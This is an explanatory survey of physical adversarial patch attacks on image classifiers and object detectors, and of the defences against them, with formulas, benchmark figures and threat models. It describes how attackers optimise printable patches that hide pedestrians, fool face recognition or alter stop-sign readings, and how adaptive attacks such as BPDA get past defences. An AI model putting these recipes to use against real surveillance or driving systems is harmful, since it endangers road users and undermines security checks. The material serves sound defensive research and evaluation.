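# Defences against physical adversarial attacks, and how to tell whether a defence is strong

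## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what must a defence achieve?

A physical adversarial attack is a change to real objects, or to the light falling on them, designed to make a machine-learning system misread the image from its sensor. The attack can use a sticker on a road sign, patterned spectacles or a square of printed cardboard held against the chest. A defence is any addition to the system or its training that keeps the output correct despite the attack, or at least raises an alarm. Most of the research concerns camera systems that recognise faces, detect pedestrians or read traffic signs, and nearly all of it dates from 2016 or later.

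Physical attacks grew out of earlier work on digital ones. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by when the attacker intervenes. A digital attacker edits pixels after the camera has captured them, while a physical attacker alters the scene, or puts something in front of the lens, beforehand. The physical attacker has much less control because the printer, distance, angle, lighting, lens and sensor noise all distort the pattern before it reaches the recognition system.

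### Classifiers, detectors and trackers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "toaster". The class with the highest probability is its answer.

An object detector also has to locate things. It predicts a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. The widely used YOLO family of detectors does all this in a single pass. YOLOv2, for example, divides the image into a coarse grid and makes five predictions in each cell. Each prediction contains the position and size of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region.

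A tracker links detection boxes from one video frame to the next, so that a pedestrian keeps the same identity as she moves and is not dropped after one missed detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that trackers typically keep an object they no longer detect for less than three seconds.

Modern versions of these systems use neural networks, which are differentiable, so one can compute how a small change in any pixel would raise or lower a given score. Engineers use these gradients to adjust the network's weights during training, but an attacker can use them to adjust the pixels while holding the weights fixed. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated such an attack in *Adversarial Patch*. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when they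 placed a small printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. They explained that a classifier must give one label to a scene containing several things, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, report that later work with smaller patches did not support this explanation. They add that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors, where the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes rather than a single label.

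### Why a patch suits the physical world

The classic digital attack changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small for people to see. Formally, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that produces the wrong output while no pixel differs from the original $x$ by more than a small bound $\varepsilon$. This method has two weaknesses in the physical world. It requires control of the whole image, but an attacker cannot repaint everything behind a road sign. The changes are also too faint to survive printing and photography. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a paper on face recognition by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, found that a digital attack on a whole face needed to shift the average pixel by only 1.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9, more than ten times as much.

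Earlier experiments showed that some faint changes still work when printed and photographed with a phone camera facing the page almost squarely, but they tend to stop working once the viewpoint shifts.

An adversarial patch reverses the bargain. The attacker gives up most of the image and in return may do anything at all within a confined region. Sharma and colleagues write the attacked image as

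$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $m$ is a mask with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The letters are adapted here.) Outside the mask the picture stays as it was. Inside, the pattern replaces it completely, with strong colours and contrasts that a camera can pick up from some distance.

People can see an adversarial patch, but that may not stop the attack. Brown and colleagues pointed out that many systems run with no person checking each input, and that a passer-by who notices an odd sticker may take it for art. They also made patches disguised to resemble a tie-dye pattern, which kept much of their effect. Later researchers developed the idea into naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures. Patches are also a problem for defenders because a network trained to tolerate faint changes across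 the whole image has no particular protection against a large change in one place.

### How an attacker makes a patch

The attacker wants one pattern that works on many images, since nobody can know in advance exactly what the camera will capture. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of defences, give the general recipe for such a universal patch. With the average over transformations written out, it reads

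$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,p,t)),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\,L_{tv}(p).$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ an image from a collection $X$, and $t$ a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, $f$ is the network under attack, and $y$ is the label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the attacker gets what he wants. To hide a person, he can set the loss equal to the detector's highest objectness score, so that minimising it makes the detector less likely to report anything. To make the detector report an object that is not there, he would reward a high score instead. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises patterns that are not smooth.

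The attacker starts with a patch of random colours. He pastes it into a batch of images under random transformations, runs the network, and computes the loss. He then traces the gradient back through the network and the pasting step to the patch's pixels, changes those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process from the pasting step.

The averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT) and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). An ordinary attack finds a pattern that works for one exact arrangement of pixels, and a slight turn of the camera destroys that arrangement. EOT instead optimises the pattern to work on average across turns, shifts and lighting changes. In a test on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class, the classifier gave the altered images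 the target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. Athalye and colleagues then treated the rendering of a solid object as another transformation and 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. In 100 photographs of the turtle from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

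With EOT, a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that synthetic transformations may miss physical effects, so they added real photographs of signs at different distances and angles to the optimisation. Attackers can also use EOT against a defence that contains random steps, by treating the randomness as another transformation to average over.

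Two penalties help the pattern through the printer and the camera. Total variation, the $L_{tv}$ of the formula, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{tv}(p)=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{d_{\text{down}}^{\,2}+d_{\text{right}}^{\,2}},$$

where $d_{\text{down}}$ and $d_{\text{right}}$ are the differences in value between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. Cameras blur abrupt jumps between adjacent pixels, so an attack that depends on such jumps would be lost. The non-printability score deals with colour. A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a screen can show, and the score grows as the patch uses colours far from the printable ones. Sharif and colleagues, who introduced it, printed a palette of colours, photographed the sheet, and reduced the result to 30 representative printable colours. For each pixel they multiplied together the distances to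 all 30, so that a pixel matching any one of them scores zero. A later variant simply takes the distance to the nearest printable colour. Brown and colleagues left this penalty out, and suggested that the omission might explain why their printed patch did less well against a phone app than the digital results had led them to expect.

### Three early demonstrations

Sharif and colleagues presented the eyeglass frames in 2016. They printed patterned frame fronts on glossy paper, for about 22 US cents each, and attached them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in front of two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. Each wearer went unrecognised in at least 80% of the images, though one needed larger frames to evade the smaller network at all. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from about 16% to 100% depending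 on the wearer and the target. The researchers had full knowledge of both networks. They photographed the wearers with neutral expressions, at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows, so the conditions were closer to those at an entrance gate than on a street.

Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack outdoors by arranging black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit of 45. In still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, the best sticker design succeeded every time. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, it succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The setup somewhat favoured the attacker, however, because the researchers had built the classifiers themselves and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, which a real car has to do automatically. With a partly random crop, the targeted success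 rate fell to about 70%.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a patch that hides people from a detector. People are a harder target than stop signs because they vary in clothing, build and pose. The researchers optimised the patch over many photographs of pedestrians to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, then pasted it digitally into test images. At a fixed threshold, YOLOv2 detected 26.46% of people with the optimised patch, compared with 87.14% of people with a patch of random noise. (The baseline without a patch was 100% by construction, because the same detector had supplied the reference boxes.) They also filmed a printed version, about 40 centimetres square, and reported that it works quite well, but gave no count of detections. They noted that the patch has to be in the right position and does not transfer well to detectors of a very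 different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

These results established that the attacks are possible, but the best evidence so far on how well they work against products on sale is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source network and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet the attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars. One likely reason for the low average is that many of these cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise register the sign. It also matters that the researchers could not look inside the cars' networks, so they had to build their patches on other networks and hope that the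 effect would carry over.

### Threat models

A success rate means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For physical attacks, three headings are enough.

Attackers differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the network and its parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either send the system many test inputs or build the attack on a substitute network, as Wang and colleagues did. Eykholt and colleagues defended white-box tests, which may look unrealistic, on the grounds that an attacker may reconstruct a close copy of a car's network and that defenders need to know what the strongest attacker could do. Whether the attacker knows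 about the defence is a separate question. A static attack is built against the undefended system, while an adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind.

The threat model must specify how large the patches may be, how many there may be, where they may go and whether they must look innocent. A patch confined to the corners of a picture is a much weaker threat than one that can cover the object itself. Physical attackers can also use methods other than patches, for example projecting light or placing a transparent film over the lens. Threat models usually assume that attackers cannot tamper with the training data.

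An untargeted attacker's goal is any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In face recognition, these are called dodging and impersonation. Against detectors, a hiding attack makes an object disappear from the output, and an appearing attack adds one that does not exist. A defence can be good against one goal and useless against another, so a claim of robustness holds only for the threat model under which it was tested or proved.

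### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

For a classifier, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, define the quantity that a defender wants to raise. In slightly simplified notation, robust accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\min_{p\in P,\;l\in L}\mathbb{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l))=y\big]\Big].$$

$P$ is the set of patches the threat model allows, $L$ is the set of allowed locations, and $y$ is the correct label of image $x$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. An image counts as 1 after taking the minimum only if the classifier is right for every allowed patch in every allowed location. The expectation averages this value over images.

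Nobody can compute robust accuracy directly for a realistic network, because there are too many possible patches to try. A colour patch of 42 by 42 pixels has 5,292 adjustable values, each with 256 levels. A test therefore uses only the patches that a particular attack finds, instead of taking the minimum over all patches. An image counts as 0 if one of them fools the classifier, but if none does, a better patch may still exist. This makes accuracy under any attack an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Chiang and colleagues warn that the bound can be very loose.

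For some defences, one can prove that no allowed patch can change the classifier's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that have such a proof and are classified correctly. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because images without a proof may also be safe. For example, if the best known attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images and 25 are classified correctly with a proof, robust accuracy is between 25% and 60%. A stronger attack or a sharper proof could narrow that range.

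The formula takes the minimum inside the average, so the attacker may choose a new patch for each image, whereas the patch objective uses one universal patch for all of them. Accuracy under a universal patch is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and is usually higher. This means the formula usually understates how well a defence would do against an attacker who must print one sticker and leave it in place. For the same reason, surviving a set of ready-made universal patches is fairly weak evidence of robustness as the formula defines it.

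### Other scores in use

Clean accuracy is accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches his stated goal, and its denominator needs checking. Eykholt and colleagues counted only those views in which the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{views read correctly when clean and as the target when attacked}}{\text{views read correctly when clean}}.$$

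This keeps the system's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. Other researchers use different denominators. For example, the 6.67% reported by Wang and colleagues is a share of test combinations, not of video frames.

A detector's score should account for both missed objects and false boxes. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds in one number, where higher is better. In the common form AP@0.5, a box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. AP and attack success rate (ASR) can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment, because AP also falls when the detector reports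 objects that aren't there, and those errors may be unrelated to the attacker's goal.

### What a defence returns, and what it costs

Sharma and colleagues distinguish patch detection, which determines whether and where an image contains a patch, from patch defence, which cancels the patch's effect on the output. Which one is needed depends on the application. Detection is enough at a guarded door, where the system can keep the door shut and call someone to check the visitor's badge. For a surveillance camera, an alarm about a suspicious pattern may be as useful as detecting the person who carries it. But a car approaching a junction has to recognise the stop sign, and a warning that something in the image looks wrong isn't enough to identify it. If the car stops whenever there is an alarm, an attacker who only wants to stop it can also set off the alarm on purpose.

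Every defence has drawbacks when there is no attack, which is nearly all the time. One is lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images), since a method that erases suspicious regions will sometimes erase a real object. Chiang and colleagues cite an early defence of this kind that lost 12% of its accuracy on clean images. Another is false alarms, which add up quickly in video. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand frames would mean 108 alarms an hour unless the system first combined evidence from several frames.

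A defence can be too slow to use. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, one of the most effective defences in their benchmark, took about 30 seconds per image. In the drive-by test of Eykholt and colleagues, the approach to the stop sign began about 250 feet away, a distance a car would cover in under nine seconds at 20 miles per hour.

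## How do defences that find and remove the attack pattern work?

The largest family of defences cleans the picture before the recognition network processes it. One step marks the pixels that appear to belong to a patch, and the next overwrites them. If the mask $M$ holds ones for pixels to keep and zeros for suspicious pixels, the cleaned image is

$$\hat{x}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot c,$$

where $c$ is the filling, which may be black, grey, an average colour or newly generated scenery. The recognition network usually needs no retraining, so engineers can add such a defence to a system they already have.

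The hard part of removing a patch is finding it. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured how well removal would work if the defender knew exactly where the patch was. A patch covering 2% of the picture cut a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 81.62% to 14.35%. Blanking exactly the right pixels restored it to 81.42%. Removal recovers less accuracy when the patch is large, because the patch also hides part of the scene. With patches covering 9% of remote-sensing images, blanking the right pixels gave an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 92.9% before the attack. A real defender doesn't know where the patch is, so each method relies on some property that patches are supposed to have and ordinary scenes are supposed to lack.

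### Clues inside the recognition network

One such property is the patch's influence on the answer. In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) observed that when a patch decides the classification, the pixels that matter form one dense cluster, whereas in an ordinary photograph they are more scattered. His defence, which later papers call Digital Watermarking, treats the patch like a watermark stamped on the picture.

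The defence works back through the network from the classifier's answer to compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel contributed to that answer. It keeps the pixels above a threshold, fills small holes in the map, discards any cluster below a minimum area and blacks out the parts of the picture under the remaining clusters.

This goes wrong when the correct answer also depends on one compact region. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) pointed out in *Local Gradients Smoothing* that the saliency map of an unattacked picture marks the object itself, so the defence erases what the classifier should recognise. Hayes reported that the defence lowered one classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer and colleagues measured a fall from 75.61% to 52.77% with a different classifier on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The defended classifier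 did better on pictures with a small patch, at 67.70%, presumably because the saliency map then marked the patch and the defence left the object alone.

A patch can also evade these defences if it influences the classifier just enough to cause an error. In Hayes's tests with patches covering 2% of the image, his defence removed the effect of about 95% of those optimised to produce a chosen class with high confidence, but only 63% of those whose optimisation had stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Hayes also showed how an attacker who knows about the defence can bypass it.

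Z-Mask uses the network's activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute on the way to an answer. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers preserve the rough layout of the picture, so that an unusual activation points to a region of the image. They measure how unusual an activation is by its Z-score,

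$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the usual mean and standard deviation. If a feature normally averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 has a Z-score of 6.

Z-Mask examines neighbouring activations together in both shallow and deep layers, and proposes suspicious regions from each layer. Brau (2023), the published version of the same paper, describes how Z-Mask uses several thresholds to combine these proposals into a mask. The method assumes that a patch must push some features far outside their normal range to outweigh the rest of the scene. A patch that reached its goal with ordinary activations would go undetected, while an unfamiliar but harmless object might exceed the thresholds.

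### Sharp changes and high entropy

Other defences examine only the pixels, so they need no access to the recognition network. Naseer and colleagues' Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) is based on the observation that a patch concentrates sharp changes in one place. "Gradient" here means how quickly values change from one pixel to the next, and is unrelated to the network's gradients.

The program first computes the size of this change at every pixel, $\lVert\nabla x\rVert$, and rescales it so that the smoothest point in the picture gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1:

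$$g=\frac{\lVert\nabla x\rVert-\lVert\nabla x\rVert_{\min}}{\lVert\nabla x\rVert_{\max}-\lVert\nabla x\rVert_{\min}}.$$

It then passes over the picture in overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels. Where the average of $g$ in a window is 0.1 or less, the program sets $g$ to zero and leaves the pixels alone. Elsewhere it darkens each pixel in proportion to its gradient:

$$\hat{x}=x\,(1-\lambda g).$$

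The factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the defence darkens a pixel for a given gradient. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its normalised gradient is 0.9, its brightness falls to $0.8\times(1-0.9)=0.08$, which is nearly black. If the gradient is only 0.2, the brightness falls to $0.8\times(1-0.2)=0.64$, so a smoother patch keeps four fifths of its brightness.

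Naseer and colleagues used stronger settings, with $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 2.3, and capped the product $\lambda g$ at 1. At $\lambda = 2.3$, every pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black, but a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness. A patch smooth enough to stay below the window threshold passes through unchanged at any value of $\lambda$.

Raising $\lambda$ increases protection but lowers clean accuracy. Naseer and colleagues tested the method against LaVAN, an attack that optimises a separate patch for each picture. The classifier's clean accuracy was 75.61% without the defence, 72.72% with $\lambda=1.5$ and 71.05% with $\lambda=2.3$. With patches covering about 4% of the picture, its accuracy was 0.78% without the defence, 55.67% with $\lambda=1.5$ and 69.37% with $\lambda=2.3$. The attacks were static, and the patches were placed near the border of the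 picture, where they were least likely to cover the main object.

LGS assumes that patches are sharp and that fine detail matters little for recognition. The first assumption is doubtful for printed patches. Zheng and colleagues note that most current patches are optimised with a total variation penalty, so darkening sharp pixels does not remove them. In their benchmark, they used LGS only to locate patches and then filled the marked region completely. The second assumption fails when lettering, foliage or other fine natural texture helps to identify an object. Chiang and colleagues later broke both LGS and Digital Watermarking with attacks designed for them.

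Jedi replaces sharpness with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a region are. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$, Shannon's entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A window of a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8 bits. The order of the pixels doesn't affect its entropy, so a smooth transition through many shades can have high entropy even though LGS would barely change it.

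In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) argued that a universal patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area. They cut 50 by 50 pixel windows from patches and from ordinary photographs, and found that the patches' mean entropy was at least about 30% higher. They also tracked one patch as it was optimised from a uniform square, and its entropy quickly rose past that of natural images to nearly that of random noise. The entropy distributions of patches and natural images overlap slightly, however, because some natural scenes are also very busy.

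Jedi turns this into a mask in several steps. A sliding window produces a map of local entropy across the picture, and the program keeps the places above a threshold,

$$\text{threshold}=\mu_{\text{clean}}+(w_{\text{tolerance}}+w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}.$$

The mean and standard deviation come from clean images of the same kind. The operator chooses the first weight according to how cautious they want to be. The second adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current picture, so that a forest is not mistaken for one large patch. The program then deletes scattered fragments, which mostly come from natural edges.

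The remaining fragments may cover only part of the patch. A small autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild complete data from incomplete data, expands them into a full patch shape. Finally, the program fills the shape from its edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels, a technique called inpainting.

The obvious way to evade Jedi is to use a patch with low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues tried to make one by periodically pausing the optimisation to merge similar colours until the entropy fell below a limit. The resulting patches partly evaded detection, but their success rate against the undefended classifier dropped from 64% to 8%. This supports the idea that strong patches need high entropy, but a better search procedure might still find a strong patch with low entropy, and the researchers say the idea still needs a theoretical proof.

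Their results on naturalistic patches are less clear than their summary, which says Jedi copes with such patches about as well as with ordinary ones. On INRIA, a set of outdoor pedestrian photographs, Jedi accurately located only 38.8% of the naturalistic patches, compared with 73.11% for LGS. In three other pairings of patches and photographs, it located between 87% and 93%. The autoencoder also relies on an assumption about what patches look like, because it learned from masks with their likely positions, sizes and shapes. Jedi did badly against LaVAN in a later test, and Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) suggested in *DIFFender* that this narrow training might be the reason.

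All these methods compare one measured quantity with a threshold. *Saliuitl* (Victorica, 2025) lists reliance on fixed thresholds among the main shortcomings of existing defences. This criticism applies only partly to Jedi, which adjusts its threshold for each image, but by a rule fixed in advance. An attacker who knows the quantity and how the threshold is set can work out what value the attack must stay below.

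### Networks trained to find patches

Engineers can train a network on many attacked pictures so that it learns what patches look like, instead of choosing a clue by hand. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as patch or background. Its training includes attacks aimed at the segmentation network itself. The pixels labelled as patch form a rough mask, which a completion step extends to a whole patch shape, because the attack can still work if even a thin strip of the patch remains. The completion step works only if the defender has correctly anticipated what shapes patches will take.

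PatchZero also labels individual pixels but assumes nothing about the patch's shape. Its detector estimates the probability that each pixel is untouched, and PatchZero masks the pixels that score below 0.5. It widens the masked area by a few pixels because the detector sometimes misses the patch's border, then fills the area with the average colour of the training images. Recognition networks usually subtract this average from their input, so the filled area becomes zero, which explains the name.

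The cut-off also hinders attacks that rely on gradients. A tiny change to a pixel almost never moves the mask from 0 to 1, so the gradient through this step is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to fool the detector. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. BPDA uses the real cut-off when computing the output but replaces it with a similar smooth function, here an S-shaped curve, when computing gradients. The attacker can then optimise one patch against the patch detector and the recognition network together.

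Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero against this attack in two stages. They began with patches that targeted only the recognition network, mixed equally with clean images. An untrained detector's gradients are more or less random, so attacks computed through it would have been misleading. Once the detector began to find these simple patches reliably, they switched to BPDA attacks and generated new ones at every training step against the detector's latest weights. After some rounds the detector could also find the adaptive patches, although it had not been obvious that this training would converge.

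The table shows their results under masked projected gradient descent, a gradient-based attack that changes only the patch. The numbers are accuracy for the two classification tasks and AP@0.5 for detection.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, patch position known | PatchZero, static attack | PatchZero, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% patch | 81.62% | 14.35% | 81.42% | 75.60% | 55.46% |
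| Remote-sensing images, 9% patch | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| PASCAL VOC detection, patch of 120 by 120 pixels | 76.4% | 10.9% | 68.8% | 66.1% | 60.0% |

Against static patches, PatchZero did almost as well as a defence that was told where the patch was. On ImageNet, the adaptive attack lowered its accuracy by another 20 points, even though the detector had been trained against attacks of this kind. Xu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety makes patches harder to detect. The object-detection result probably overstates the defence's strength, because the attack ran at a strength setting of 0.3, compared with 1.0 on ImageNet, which gave it less freedom than a printed patch would. All the adaptive results also depend on a single smooth substitute for the cut-off, and a different substitute might give a stronger attack.

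PatchZero lowered accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images by only 0.14 points, but processing the validation set took 12 minutes instead of 8. It still helped against patch shapes that were not in its training data. When a version trained only on square patches was tested on diamonds, octagons and rectangles, the object detection score fell from 27.33% to 20.67%, while the undefended object detector scored zero.

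PatchZero had more difficulty with unfamiliar textures. Against the subtlest of three attacks, a version trained on that attack scored 77.41%, while one trained on more conspicuous patterns scored 66.97%. This fits the assumption behind PatchZero that patches have strong textures unlike those of natural images. Xu and colleagues show one failure in which the detector missed a patch because its texture resembled the background. In other cases, the mask missed a few adversarial pixels, or the patch covered so much of the main object that removing it could not help.

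Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report, so the detector finds patches in the same pass as people, with very little extra computing time. Zheng and colleagues turned its patch boxes into masks to compare it with other removal methods. Ad-YOLO works only if new patches look enough like the training examples to fall into the same class. It has particular difficulty with appearing attacks, because a patch designed to make YOLO detect a person may also be labelled "person" by Ad-YOLO.

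NAPGuard is a separate detector for naturalistic patches. It is trained to focus on the features that make a patch work as an attack, and when it runs, it suppresses natural-looking features that could interfere with detection. It does worse on patches shaped like a dog or a cartoon figure because it was trained only on rectangular patches and outputs only rectangular boxes.

Some researchers had thought that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of the surrounding scene. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and other patches, and argued instead that the two groups come from different distributions of images. If they are right, a learned finder needs more varied training examples rather than a better filter for fine detail.

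PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) is meant to avoid this dependence on examples. It needs no training on patches and looks for two general signs: a region's content is unrelated to its surroundings, and its image properties differ from those of its neighbours. It draws the mask using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose network that divides pictures into regions. A patch that matches its surroundings in content and appearance would weaken both signs, and Zheng and colleagues used this idea in their adaptive attack on PAD. Harmless objects, such as a poster on a wall or a large picture on a T-shirt, can also show these signs.

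### Generative models

A network can also learn what ordinary pictures look like and flag whatever does not fit. NutNet uses an autoencoder that reproduces clean images well and other content badly. It splits the picture into pieces, compares each piece with its reconstruction, and masks any piece that differs too much. A procedure called destructive training is meant to keep the autoencoder from learning to reproduce patches too. This approach needs no catalogue of attacks, but it assumes that the clean training images cover everything the camera will normally record. It can therefore mistake an unusual background for a patch. It might also miss a patch that is close enough to an ordinary picture for the autoencoder to reproduce it well.

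DIFFender relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing random noise from them. An earlier defence, DiffPure, added noise to the whole picture and then removed it, to try to remove the attack as well. Kang and colleagues found no useful setting of this method for patches, because the patch remained when they added little noise and the scene was lost when they added a lot. But with a moderate amount of noise, they noticed that the model restored the background well and the patch badly, and that two restored versions of the same picture differed most inside the patch.

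The defence uses this difference to locate the attack pattern. It adds noise at the middle setting and has the model clean the picture twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with no text. It subtracts one result from the other, averages the difference over three repetitions, and applies a threshold. It then smooths and slightly enlarges the resulting area to make the final mask. To save time, the model makes each restored version in a single step instead of the usual long series. Blurry results are good enough because only the difference between them matters.

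The same diffusion model then repaints the masked region, this time in full and guided by a second prompt such as "clean". Kang and colleagues improved both prompts by replacing the words with adjustable numbers and tuning them on just eight attacked pictures. They tuned for accurate masks and for repaired pictures that resembled the originals, both in their pixels and in the features that the classifier computes.

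Kang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model restores patches badly. A patch may be far more complex than anything in real photographs, or it may be an ordinary picture in a place where it does not belong. Neither reason would apply to a plausible sticker in a plausible place. The full repair is slow, so the program runs it only after finding a patch.

### What happens when the defence erases an innocent region

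The choice of filling can matter more for classifiers than for detectors. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted regions for detectors and found that black did somewhat better than grey, while inpainting helped only some defences. For classifiers, Kang and colleagues found that blanking the region instead of repainting it lowered DIFFender's accuracy on clean images from 91.4% to 86.3%, and its accuracy under one attack from 88.3% to 84.0%. They explain that the masked region sometimes covers a part of the object that the classifier needs. Repainting also carries a risk, because the model fills the region with likely content, which may differ from what was there.

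If the defence blanks a region that contains no attack pattern, the effect depends on what was there. Blanking a piece of sky does no harm, but blanking a face or the lettering on a sign can make a classifier wrong or a detector miss the object, just as a successful attack would. An attacker might even provoke this with a sticker that has no effect on the recognition network but looks enough like an attack pattern that the defence erases part of the sign beneath it.

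On clean pictures of pedestrians, Zheng and colleagues measured an average AP@0.5 of 92.70% across 11 detectors without a defence. LGS lowered it to 86.64%, DIFFender to 86.55%, Jedi to 87.86% and NutNet to 89.41%. They found that LGS and NutNet in particular tend to mistake background for patches. Z-Mask and PAD lowered the score less, to 90.99% and 91.41%. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard changed it by no more than 0.02 points.

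These last three defences learned from examples of patches and rarely react to anything else, so they seldom remove harmless parts of the image but can miss an unfamiliar patch. With the original SAC, the detector's AP@0.5 was only 4.17% against AdvCloak, a rectangular pattern that hides the person carrying it. Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC on a much more varied collection of patches that did not include AdvCloak, and the score rose to 71.29%.

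## Can training or added patterns make a detector resistant?

A removal defence leaves the recognition network as vulnerable as before and tries to keep the attack pattern from reaching it. Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on correctly labelled images that contain attacks. Defenders can also leave the network unchanged and add a pattern to the image, either to cancel the attack or to expose it.

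### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ until its average error on the training images is small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the threat model allows. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is now the network's training loss, which is large when the answer is wrong, so the attacker wants to raise it.

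At each step, the training program looks for the inner maximum by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. It then holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on them. For the next batch, it creates new attacks against the updated network. The search may miss the worst attack, so the network only learns to resist the attacks the program found.

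The set $\Delta$ determines which changes the training covers. In the most studied version, $\Delta$ contains every image change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most a small amount, often 4/255 of the full range. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the patch version by confining the change to a masked region and raising the limit to as much as the full range, which is about 64 times the 4/255 limit. Neither set contains the other, so a low loss on faint changes does not guarantee a low loss on patches.

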